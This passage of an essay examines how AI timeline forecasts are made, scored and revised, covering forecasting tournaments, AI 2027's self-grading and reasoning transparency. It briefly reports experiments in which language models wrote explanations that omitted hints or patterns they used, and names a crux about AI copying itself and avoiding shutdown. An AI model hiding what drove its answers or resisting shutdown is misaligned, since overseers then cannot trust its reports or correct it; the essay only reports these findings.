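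By 2025, many of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Overall, the two groups had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters had underestimated it more. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, compared with about 25% for the experts. The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win a gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

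These results are more relevant to AI timelines than to extinction risk. The institute found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the scores don't show which side was right about that risk. But forecasters who predicted the olympiad result five or ten years too late were wrong about when an AI capability would arrive. That is a reason to move forecasts by people with the same views to earlier dates, though four benchmarks are too few to show by how much. The benchmarks also measure narrow skills, and someone could have expected slow progress in mathematics for reasons that have little to do with AGI.

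### The adversarial collaboration

One explanation for the lack of movement was that the tournament had too many questions and too little time for each. So in 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, half concerned about AI risk and half skeptical, to discuss that topic alone. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, they read background material, questioned experts and discussed each other's arguments. The institute published the results in 2024.

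The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad, fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They could still have disagreed about whether this would happen by 2035 or by 2085, but their forecasts show that people can disagree widely about risk even when they agree that powerful AI will probably arrive this century.

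Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change a person's forecast. For C and D, who gave AGI by 2035 a 20% and a 70% chance, a good crux might be whether AI systems will be able to complete most month-long software projects by 2028.

| | C | D | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| AGI by 2035 if the answer is yes | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
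| AGI by 2035 if the answer is no | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| AGI by 2035 now | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

Either answer will shrink their disagreement from 50 points to 20. Both answers can do this only because C and D expect different ones. If both had thought yes and no equally likely, each person's present forecast would be the average of her forecasts after a yes and after a no, so the gaps between C and D after the two answers would have to average 50 points. If one answer brought them closer, the other would have to move them further apart. So two people who expect the same things to happen by 2030 can't expect those events to reduce their disagreement.

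The collaboration ran into this difficulty. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point. It concluded that most of the disagreement came from different views of the more distant future and basic differences in outlook, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument that no past case supports.

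Schwarz and colleagues offer another explanation in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*. They think the participants would probably have converged more if they had used shared quantitative models. They searched the institute's 150-page report for the people who built four such models and found only two references, both to a podcast appearance by Davidson.

Nobody has tested the bet, but it seems more promising for dates, where Kokotajlo and Lifland already share a model, although they agreed about a great deal before they built it. The same essay gives a reason to doubt that it would work for risk. In a 2022 exercise the essay describes, superforecasters answered questions taken directly from a model of AI risk but apparently appealed to no model in their answers. People who share a model can still put different numbers into it, and someone who distrusts long theoretical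 arguments may distrust the model for the same reason.

Agreement may also be the wrong goal. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers mainly need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. They sort the disputes about AGI into three cruxes: how far present methods can go, how quickly capabilities will grow, and how fast the effects will spread through society. By that standard the collaboration made some progress, because it ruled out several simple explanations for the disagreement, though it didn't show outsiders which group to believe.

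### An argument about dates

In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski discuss dates directly. Demski gave roughly a 50% chance that AI capable of rapidly and repeatedly improving itself would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thought that people who make such forecasts leave out a premise. They observe that AI can do many new tasks and conclude that it will soon do truly original work, and he wanted to know what justified that conclusion.

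Demski began with an argument he called naive. GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because these systems learn mostly from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

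He then gave a different reason for expecting progress to continue. Developers had already changed their methods twice to get past such a limit. First they trained models on people's judgments of which answers were better, which helps because people can often recognise a better answer than they can write. Later they trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't depend on human judgment. Since developers had made two such changes in four years, he thought a third was likely.

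Demski kept his conclusion after an objection to his first argument, but the objection didn't address the companies' ability to change methods, which he had said was a major part of his view. Keeping the conclusion would count heavily against him if the first argument had been his main reason. Readers can judge this only if a forecaster says beforehand how much each argument matters, for example that his 50% would fall to 35% without a particular argument.

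The exchange did narrow the disagreement. Both men agreed that the language models of 2025 did poorly on novel problems and needed far more data than a person to learn the same thing. Demski said that these weaknesses would point to longer timelines if they lasted. He doubted that they would, partly because small language models in a research competition had learned surprisingly well from about as much text as a child hears. The two still disagreed about whether the weaknesses were permanent features of the method, and later systems can provide evidence on that.

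Demski also wrote that for several years his timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. After talking with Benson-Tilsen, his median for superintelligence was decades away, and after talking with Kokotajlo it was a few years away. If this is common, a published rationale may reflect whom a forecaster has talked to as much as what the evidence supports. Each friend may also have had good arguments that Demski later forgot. He could check this by writing down the best arguments from both sides and forecasting with the whole list in front of him.

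*AI 2027* had also influenced him, but he named the argument that did, which was that AI doesn't have to improve at everything to become much more powerful, because systems that are good enough at AI research could fix the remaining weaknesses later. A reader can reasonably take that claim from a scenario because it doesn't depend on the details of the story.

### Grading explanations

Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2022 that tournaments on distant risks should reward good explanations as well as good forecasts. Because it is impractical to wait until 2100 to learn which explanations were right, they suggested having other skilled forecasters grade them. A forecaster would predict how insightful a separate group of top forecasters will find an explanation, and would earn more for a more accurate prediction. If the groups can't communicate, her best strategy is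 probably to work out what a careful reader would think of the explanation.

The scheme rewards agreement with other judges, so its results are only as good as their judgment. Experienced forecasters who rated the same rationales in the older tournament often disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters, and they tended to rate longer rationales higher. Someone trying to predict their ratings could therefore do well by favoring long explanations. Raters did better in the 2025 study, where they were asked how much a rationale had helped them update their own forecasts, so the wording of the task may matter a great deal.

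Chang and colleagues judged explanations by whether people who read them then made more accurate forecasts, a measure that depends less on taste. It requires questions that can be answered soon. For AGI, organisers could show readers an explanation of why progress will be slow or fast, then score their forecasts of next year's benchmark results. An explanation that improved those forecasts would deserve some credit, though it could still be wrong about the decades after that.

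Scoring all 55,463 rationales with a language model cost Karvetski and colleagues only about $400. But the people who wrote the rationales didn't know that a model would grade them. If prizes depended on the grade, forecasters would learn to mention base rates and sound less certain whether or not they had changed how they think, and the grade would be a weaker predictor of accuracy.

### Reasons written by AI forecasters

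AI systems now make forecasts too, and one won a seasonal Metaculus Cup in 2026. They can write pages of reasons for every number, but the Cup scores only the forecasts. A win is therefore evidence that the probabilities were good, but not that the written reasons explain them.

Experimental evidence suggests that such reasons can be incomplete. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that left out the pattern, much like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Neither experiment involved forecasting,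 and newer systems may do better or worse.

Researchers can test AI forecasters in a way that is impossible with people, by removing one piece of evidence, asking the same system the same question hundreds of times, and checking whether the probability changes. Suppose an AI forecaster gives chip shortages as its main reason for putting the probability of AGI by 2035 at only 30%. Its forecast should rise when researchers tell it to assume that there will be no shortage. If the forecast stays at 30%, it did not depend on the stated reason. If it rises to 45%, the reason did affect the forecast, and people can then ask whether chip shortages should matter that much.

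## Can a timeline forecast be tested before the event?

Removing a reason can show whether an AI forecaster's 30% estimate depends on it, but not whether the estimate is good. People usually judge a forecast by waiting for the outcome. For "AGI by 2035", that could take until the end of 2035, when it will be too late to prepare. Anyone who wants to know sooner which forecasts to trust has to rely on indirect evidence.

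### What a year without AGI shows

Suppose that in 2020 a cautious forecaster gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and a bold one gave it 20%. If 2026 ends without AGI, the cautious forecaster will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the bold one 80%. The result would favor the cautious forecaster by 0.97/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should then be about 55% confident in the cautious one. She would need about 15 independent results of the same strength to reach 95%.

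AGI's arrival would have taught her much more, favoring the bold forecaster by 0.20/0.03, or almost 7 to 1. Its absence also becomes more informative as time passes. Suppose the two forecasters' cumulative curves continue like this:

| AGI by the end of | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster | If it hasn't arrived, the evidence favors caution by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 20% | 3% | 1.2 to 1 |
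| 2030 | 50% | 8% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2035 | 75% | 15% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 2040 | 85% | 25% | 5 to 1 |

Each ratio covers the whole wait since 2020, so multiplying the rows together would count the same years more than once. Even after fourteen more years without AGI, there would be a one-in-six chance that the bold forecaster had the better curve.

If powerful AI fails to arrive by a forecast date, that is stronger evidence about forecasts that were confident it would arrive soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will come true. If Anthropic's prediction amounts to a 70% chance and no such AI exists by then, the evidence will favor the 6% forecast over the 70% one by 0.94/0.30, or about 3 to 1.

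These ratios apply only if people agree that AGI hasn't arrived, which Huang would dispute. Forecasters can also attach conditions that make non-arrival harder to interpret. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, because they think this is more informative than guessing how much governments will slow it down. If a government restricts AI training in 2028, the absence of AGI in 2030 will therefore be little evidence against their forecast.

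### Predictions since the 1950s

People have been predicting human-level AI for more than seventy years, so some of their dates have already passed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year by which they thought human-level AI was 50% likely if they gave one.

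The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts. Among experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) among non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper also tested the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

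The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" appeared in it 62 times, exactly the reported number of experts. The comparison's two authors agreed that they had made a mistake. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others had been counted as both experts and non-experts.

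The paper accidentally compared predictions based on unexplained expert judgment with a group that included predictions based on models and arguments. The predicted dates looked similar in both groups, but the groups were too muddled to show that stated reasons make no difference to them. For example, non-experts who relied on experts counted as "expert authority". AI Impacts also suspects that whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil, for instance, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

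Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show whether this is because AGI researchers know more than other people or because optimists are more likely to become AGI researchers.

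The original paper's finding that predictions were commonly fifty years apart still holds after the correction. If two predicted dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, whatever happens, which makes it a bad point prediction. This is a weaker criticism of forecasters who meant their date as the middle of a wide distribution.

The fifteen failures don't show how often timeline predictions are wrong, because by 2012 only predictions of fairly early dates could have failed. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not yet be judged. The failures do show that "about twenty years from now" has been a popular answer for a long time, including in decades when it was wrong.

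### How far ahead anyone has scored AI forecasts

A database of single dates can't be used to measure calibration, which requires probabilities and many outcomes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed a set of AI questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

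Prieto found that the Metaculus forecasts were no less accurate for questions that resolved about two years after closing than for those that resolved within a year. This is only mildly encouraging for people who forecast distant events, because the forecasts weren't very accurate to begin with. They averaged 0.70 on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions with numerical answers. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. Since they had so little accuracy to lose, the lack of decline at longer range may not show much about how well people can forecast distant events.

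The waits for answers were also short compared with those for AGI. Some of the tournament's questions concerned events more than six years away, but the answers in 2023 could have come at most about four years after the commission. The persuasion tournament's 2025 scores covered about three years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. This shows that people who are good at one year's questions tend to be good at the next year's, but not that they are well calibrated on questions about twenty years ahead. Checking that would take twenty years, and AI forecasting may have changed a lot by then.

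### Predictions for the next year or two

Forecasters can get feedback much sooner by predicting what AI will do next year. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the public predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3 hours at the end of 2026, while experts and superforecasters predicted about 3.5 hours. Some feedback came on May 8, before the survey had closed, when METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

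The public's forecast was therefore already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts allowed for less than half an hour of growth over the remaining period of almost eight months. Their forecasts implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, matching METR's long-run trend. If it instead doubled every four months from May 8, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. METR might not be able to measure a horizon that long with its existing tasks, so the panel could be badly wrong and no one could tell by how much.

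Forecasts from an earlier survey of the same panel were further off. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts from late 2025 for a set of difficult programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

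A reader pointed out that the 33% was 5 problems out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2's improvement looked larger than it was. Luck may also have helped, because a system that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve at least 5 out of 15 about one time in twenty, and companies release many systems. But forecasters knew the question was about the best score and could have allowed for luck. The miss also agrees with Prieto's finding that Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks, although it overestimated growth in computing power and research papers.

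Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half of the 421 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 81% |
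| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though too high on one benchmark and clearly too low on two. The group expected faster progress than almost anyone, but still underestimated revenue by nearly half.

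The scores did little to settle the dispute about dates. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. As with cruxes, a benchmark result can't show which of two timelines is better if both predicted it. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about what high benchmark scores mean, so they could predict identical scores every year and still disagree about the date.

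Even when the predictions do differ, a handful of them is a weak test. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including video games and mathematics. In each, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If these probabilities are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But if the easier tasks really had only a 50% chance each, there would still be a 19% chance of AI doing at least four of the five.

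### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for AI Futures Project to compare its own scenario with actual progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

That average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached the predicted $500 billion in October instead of June. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of the forecasting group's 2025 model. It grew at 66% of the pace shown on the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

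The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and it didn't want them to dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

This choice moves the implied date. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and at 84% it would take 25 months, until spring 2027. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved its own estimate to mid-2028.

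The August 2026 update put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a rough summary. This was higher than the previous estimate, but the group had also changed which predictions it graded. It removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Old predictions do become less relevant, but we can't tell from the two headline figures how much of the increase came from AI progress and how much from the new list.

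Some predictions were too easy to be informative. The authors admit that the scenario's description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Other predictions were riskier and failed. The scenario predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their biggest numerical error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey they chose to measure it.

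A pace below 100% also doesn't show that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts were too early. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but by publication his median was later and Lifland's was later still. Both should therefore have expected events to move more slowly than the scenario, and a pace of 75% might be what they predicted. To test their forecasts against the observed pace, we would need to know what pace each of them had expected, and what pace someone with a median of 2050 had expected.

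Most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027, when AI takes over AI research, so the grades for 2025 and early 2026 cover only the lead-up. A skeptic who thinks this acceleration will never happen could accept every grade so far without changing her timeline. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a different forecast of AGI by 2027, has the same limitation. It marks AGI by 2027 as open and the "intelligence explosion" of 2027 to 2029 as pending.

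In the August update, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for an automated coder from time horizons, revenue and programmers' productivity, and a similar date from the 75% pace relative to *AI 2027*. He said this agreement made him somewhat more confident.

Such agreement can be a useful check, because a serious mistake in one method would probably have produced a different date. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods by judgment. He says he chose them before calculating the results, although the group concedes that its members may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The check would be stronger if three people each set the inputs for one method without seeing the others' answers.

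### What revisions can reveal

Forecasters' revisions are also evidence of how well they forecast. A rational forecaster can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average, so a critic may suspect that someone whose forecasts keep moving in the same direction is reacting too slowly to the evidence.

Rises and falls in a forecast can average out even if one is more likely than the other. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the coming year will be uneventful, which would lower her forecast to 35%, and a 10% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise it to 85%. These possibilities average 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 85%, or 40%, so her forecast is coherent. She will probably lower it next year, and she could lower it several years in a row without having made a mistake.

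Median dates are harder to judge than probabilities because they can drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster who always gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the next year has a median about 14 years away. If a year passes without AGI, her median date moves one year later. She could have predicted this shift, but it isn't irrational, because there was also a 5% chance that AGI would arrive that year.

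The Metaculus median for AGI moved against this drift, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Such a large move suggests that the earlier forecasters had missed something. They might have underestimated how much each new system should change their minds, or they might have reacted correctly to several surprises that all happened to make AGI seem closer. The site's users might also have changed, if progress in AI attracted people who already expected AGI soon.

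If each year's revision were equally likely to go either way, six in a row would go in the same direction about 3% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence against the forecasters, because we noticed the Metaculus median partly because it had moved so far. Forecasts on many other subjects have had less striking revisions that nobody discusses.

The shift toward earlier dates was also uneven. FutureSearch (2026) tracked a group of well-known forecasters and the Metaculus community. Most moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Between 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later. Then, from January to April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier.

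Someone who had noticed by early 2025 that forecasts kept moving toward earlier dates, and predicted another such move, would have been wrong. That counts against the theory that forecasters always lag behind the evidence in the same direction. The number of people who moved together is weaker evidence than it seems, since they were probably responding to the same few new systems.

Metaculus users' median date for "weakly general AI", an easier target than full AGI, also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of arrival would have moved their median eleven months later over that period simply because the AI had not yet arrived. Only a bigger shift would suggest that users had become more pessimistic about progress.

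Another test is the size of a forecaster's revisions. If a rational forecaster starts with a credence p and keeps updating until the question is resolved, the squares of her changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.24 for a credence of 40%. Each swing between 30% and 50% adds 0.04, so six swings would reach the total expected over the whole period. One forecaster could exceed the total by chance, but if most did, they would probably be overreacting to news. Demski, whose median for superintelligence used to move by decades depending on whom he had talked to last, would probably have failed this test.

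People also judge old forecasts by newer ones. In April 2025 the *AI 2027* model gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coders, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth. This comparison is somewhat informative because he had over a year of new evidence, but it would not reveal an error shared by his old and new beliefs.

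### Does short-range skill carry over to AGI?

Judging an AI timeline forecast by the forecaster's accuracy on questions about next year requires inferring how accurate they will be on a question about the next few decades. People can rely on a good weather forecaster's prediction for tomorrow without a similar inference, because they don't need to know whether the forecaster can predict the climate in 2100.

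The best argument for inferring long-range accuracy from short-range accuracy is that AGI has to come after a series of shorter steps. A forecaster who estimates each year's progress accurately will notice early if AI is speeding up or stalling, and can correct her AGI date sooner than a less accurate forecaster would. The same habits, such as checking base rates and changing one's mind a little at a time, plausibly help at both ranges. A forecaster who keeps predicting that AI will take five years to do what it then does in one also has a bias that probably affects her AGI date.

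However, Armstrong and Sotala argue that research on expertise gives reason to expect poor forecasts of AI. Experts do best on repetitive problems with quick feedback, but the arrival of AGI is a one-time event, and most forecasters have had no feedback about it. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores is much closer to the kind of problem experts do well on, so practice at it may build a skill that doesn't apply to AGI.

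The paper also distinguishes progress through steady work from progress that needs new insights. Project managers can predict steady work fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. If AGI needs only more computing power and engineering, skill at short-range forecasts should carry over reasonably well to AGI timelines. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark results is little evidence that a forecaster can predict when someone will have it. The record also cannot show which of these AGI needs.

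The objection seems stronger for distant dates than for near ones. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 is usually extrapolating current trends by a few years, so a poor record of predicting those trends undermines her main argument. Someone who expects it around 2060 may be relying on claims about what current AI lacks, and benchmark scores for 2027 provide little evidence about those claims.

Even for near dates, a forecaster's track record can fail to settle the main disagreement. Suppose two forecasters both expect time horizons to double every four months, starting from 16 hours. One thinks AGI will arrive when the horizon reaches a month of work, about 14 months later. The other thinks AI will still be unable to run a research project on its own at that point, and expects AGI in 2050. They would give the same answer to every question about time horizons and earn the same score. Asking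 them how often companies will let AI run week-long projects without supervision could show which of them was wrong before the 14 months were over.

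## What should a published forecast contain, and how can it guide decisions?

A reader can think of a question like that only if both forecasters have explained what they expect AGI to require. Many published forecasts omit this explanation, along with much of what readers need to check the predicted date or plan around it.

### What forecasters publish

Forecasts available in 2026 vary widely in how much they disclose. AI Impacts' latest survey gives researchers' dates without their reasons, and Metaculus publishes a pooled curve with users' comments beneath it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a magazine interview that AGI could arrive in two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis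 Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Ord drew his own distribution in his essay for Forethought. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's August update, started from the group's model and then adjusted its output.

| Forecast | Target | Distribution | Evidence | Step from evidence to number | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
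| AI Impacts survey | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042, from fitted curves | None given | Unknown for each respondent | Not stated |
| Metaculus | A list of tests, some involving robotics | A full curve, with a median of about 2033 in early 2026 | Whatever users put in comments | Unknown for most users; a formula pools their curves | Not stated |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | "Two to three years" | Progress in AI agents | None given | Not stated, though he names continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved |
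| Ord | AI that could take over if its aims went wrong and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Disagreement among informed people, and the width of their own distributions | Judgment | Not stated |
| Halstead | Automated coder, if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Time horizons, revenue, programmers' productivity | The model gives 70% and nearly 90%, and he lowers both | New values for the model's inputs |

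Hassabis's range is hard to interpret. In December 2025 he said AGI could still be five to ten years away, which meant the end of 2030 at the earliest. Less than a year later he said 2028 or 2029. The ranges don't overlap, so either he learned something he had thought unlikely, or the earlier range never covered most of his probability. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so the later range may not reflect exactly what he believes.

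Readers can try to adjust a forecast for who made it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while most other people had expected too little. His rule of thumb is that whatever a leader expects in six months takes six to eighteen months. Applying this rule to Hassabis's range gives two to nine years, though a rule based on 18 months of evidence may not hold over periods that long.

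The August update lets readers rerun the calculation with their own estimates. In a simplified version of the model, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. A skeptic who enters a current speedup of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible value, gets the spring of 2030. Someone who enters a fourfold speedup, the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, gets September 2027.

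The update also separates the model's output from its authors' judgment. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. Readers who trust the model more than these adjustments can use the original figures. Readers also need to check how old the figures are. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group had published a newer update by November, after METR's report from inside Anthropic led many people to reconsider their timelines.

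### Reasoning transparency

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote a guide to what he called *reasoning transparency*. A transparent analysis helps readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He mainly advises writers to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, indicate which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

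The support for a claim might be a careful study of research the writer is qualified to judge, a quick skim of research she isn't qualified to judge, an expert's opinion, or an intuition. Muehlhauser thinks writers should disclose the weak kinds too. He quotes some of his own cost estimates, which came from vague memories of conversations and which he warned might be off by a factor of ten.

Some of Muehlhauser's examples concern AI timelines. Open Philanthropy had given transformative AI within 20 years a probability of at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". Readers can see from the two figures which claim the organisation expected to survive further argument. Muehlhauser ended a report of his own with a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years for high-level machine intelligence, and called the estimate "unstable and uncertain".

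Another example shows how a writer can avoid misleading readers about where a number came from. Muehlhauser estimated the probability that various animals are conscious and published a table comparing the animals on four factors. He explained that he had first reached the probabilities by intuition, then asked himself what seemed to be influencing them, and then filled in the table. Without that explanation, readers would probably have assumed he calculated the probabilities from the table.

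Transparency takes time. Muehlhauser describes a charity review with 125 endnotes and says that most analysts shouldn't go that far. Nor does it make a forecast accurate, and a forecaster can be as sincere and as wrong about her own reasons as the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. But a short note can still tell readers a good deal. Suppose a forecaster has published only "AGI by 2035: 40%". She could write this instead:

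- **Target:** an AI system on sale that outperforms strong professionals at nine-tenths of the tasks in every desk job.
- **Distribution:** 10% by 2029, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2041 and 15% for never.
- **Main consideration:** whether present trends in AI continue until 2035, which has a 50% chance. AGI by then has a 70% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they don't.
- **Support:** a careful reading of METR's reports for the 70%, a quick look at two studies of electricity supply for the 50%, and intuition for the 10%.
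- **What would change it:** two years of falling investment would cut the 50% to 20%. AI that routinely finishes month-long projects unsupervised by 2028 would raise it to 80%.

An energy economist who thinks trends have only a 30% chance of continuing can work out a forecast of 28%. Someone worried about a secret system in a laboratory can see that the target excludes it. Readers can also calculate that her forecast should fall to 22% if investment slumps and rise to 58% if AI starts finishing month-long projects. The note also suggests what to research next, since the forecast depends heavily on the 50%, which is based on only a quick look.

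### Planning for many dates

Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates. He warns officials against choosing whichever date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because by then probably only crude responses will be possible.

Ord wants governments to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would warrant. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. They may then neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within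 five years, so he now reasons that the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

Critics accept the wide distribution but think most people should focus on early arrival, because their work would have more effect if AI comes early. They argue that few people are doing such work now, that the world will still resemble today's, and that early arrival is probably more dangerous. They add that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late. That isn't always true. For example, some AI companies have argued that they must be at the forefront because powerful AI is coming soon, and skeptics think this has sped up the technology the companies were worried about. Ord agrees that the work is more neglected now, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

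### A ten-year career

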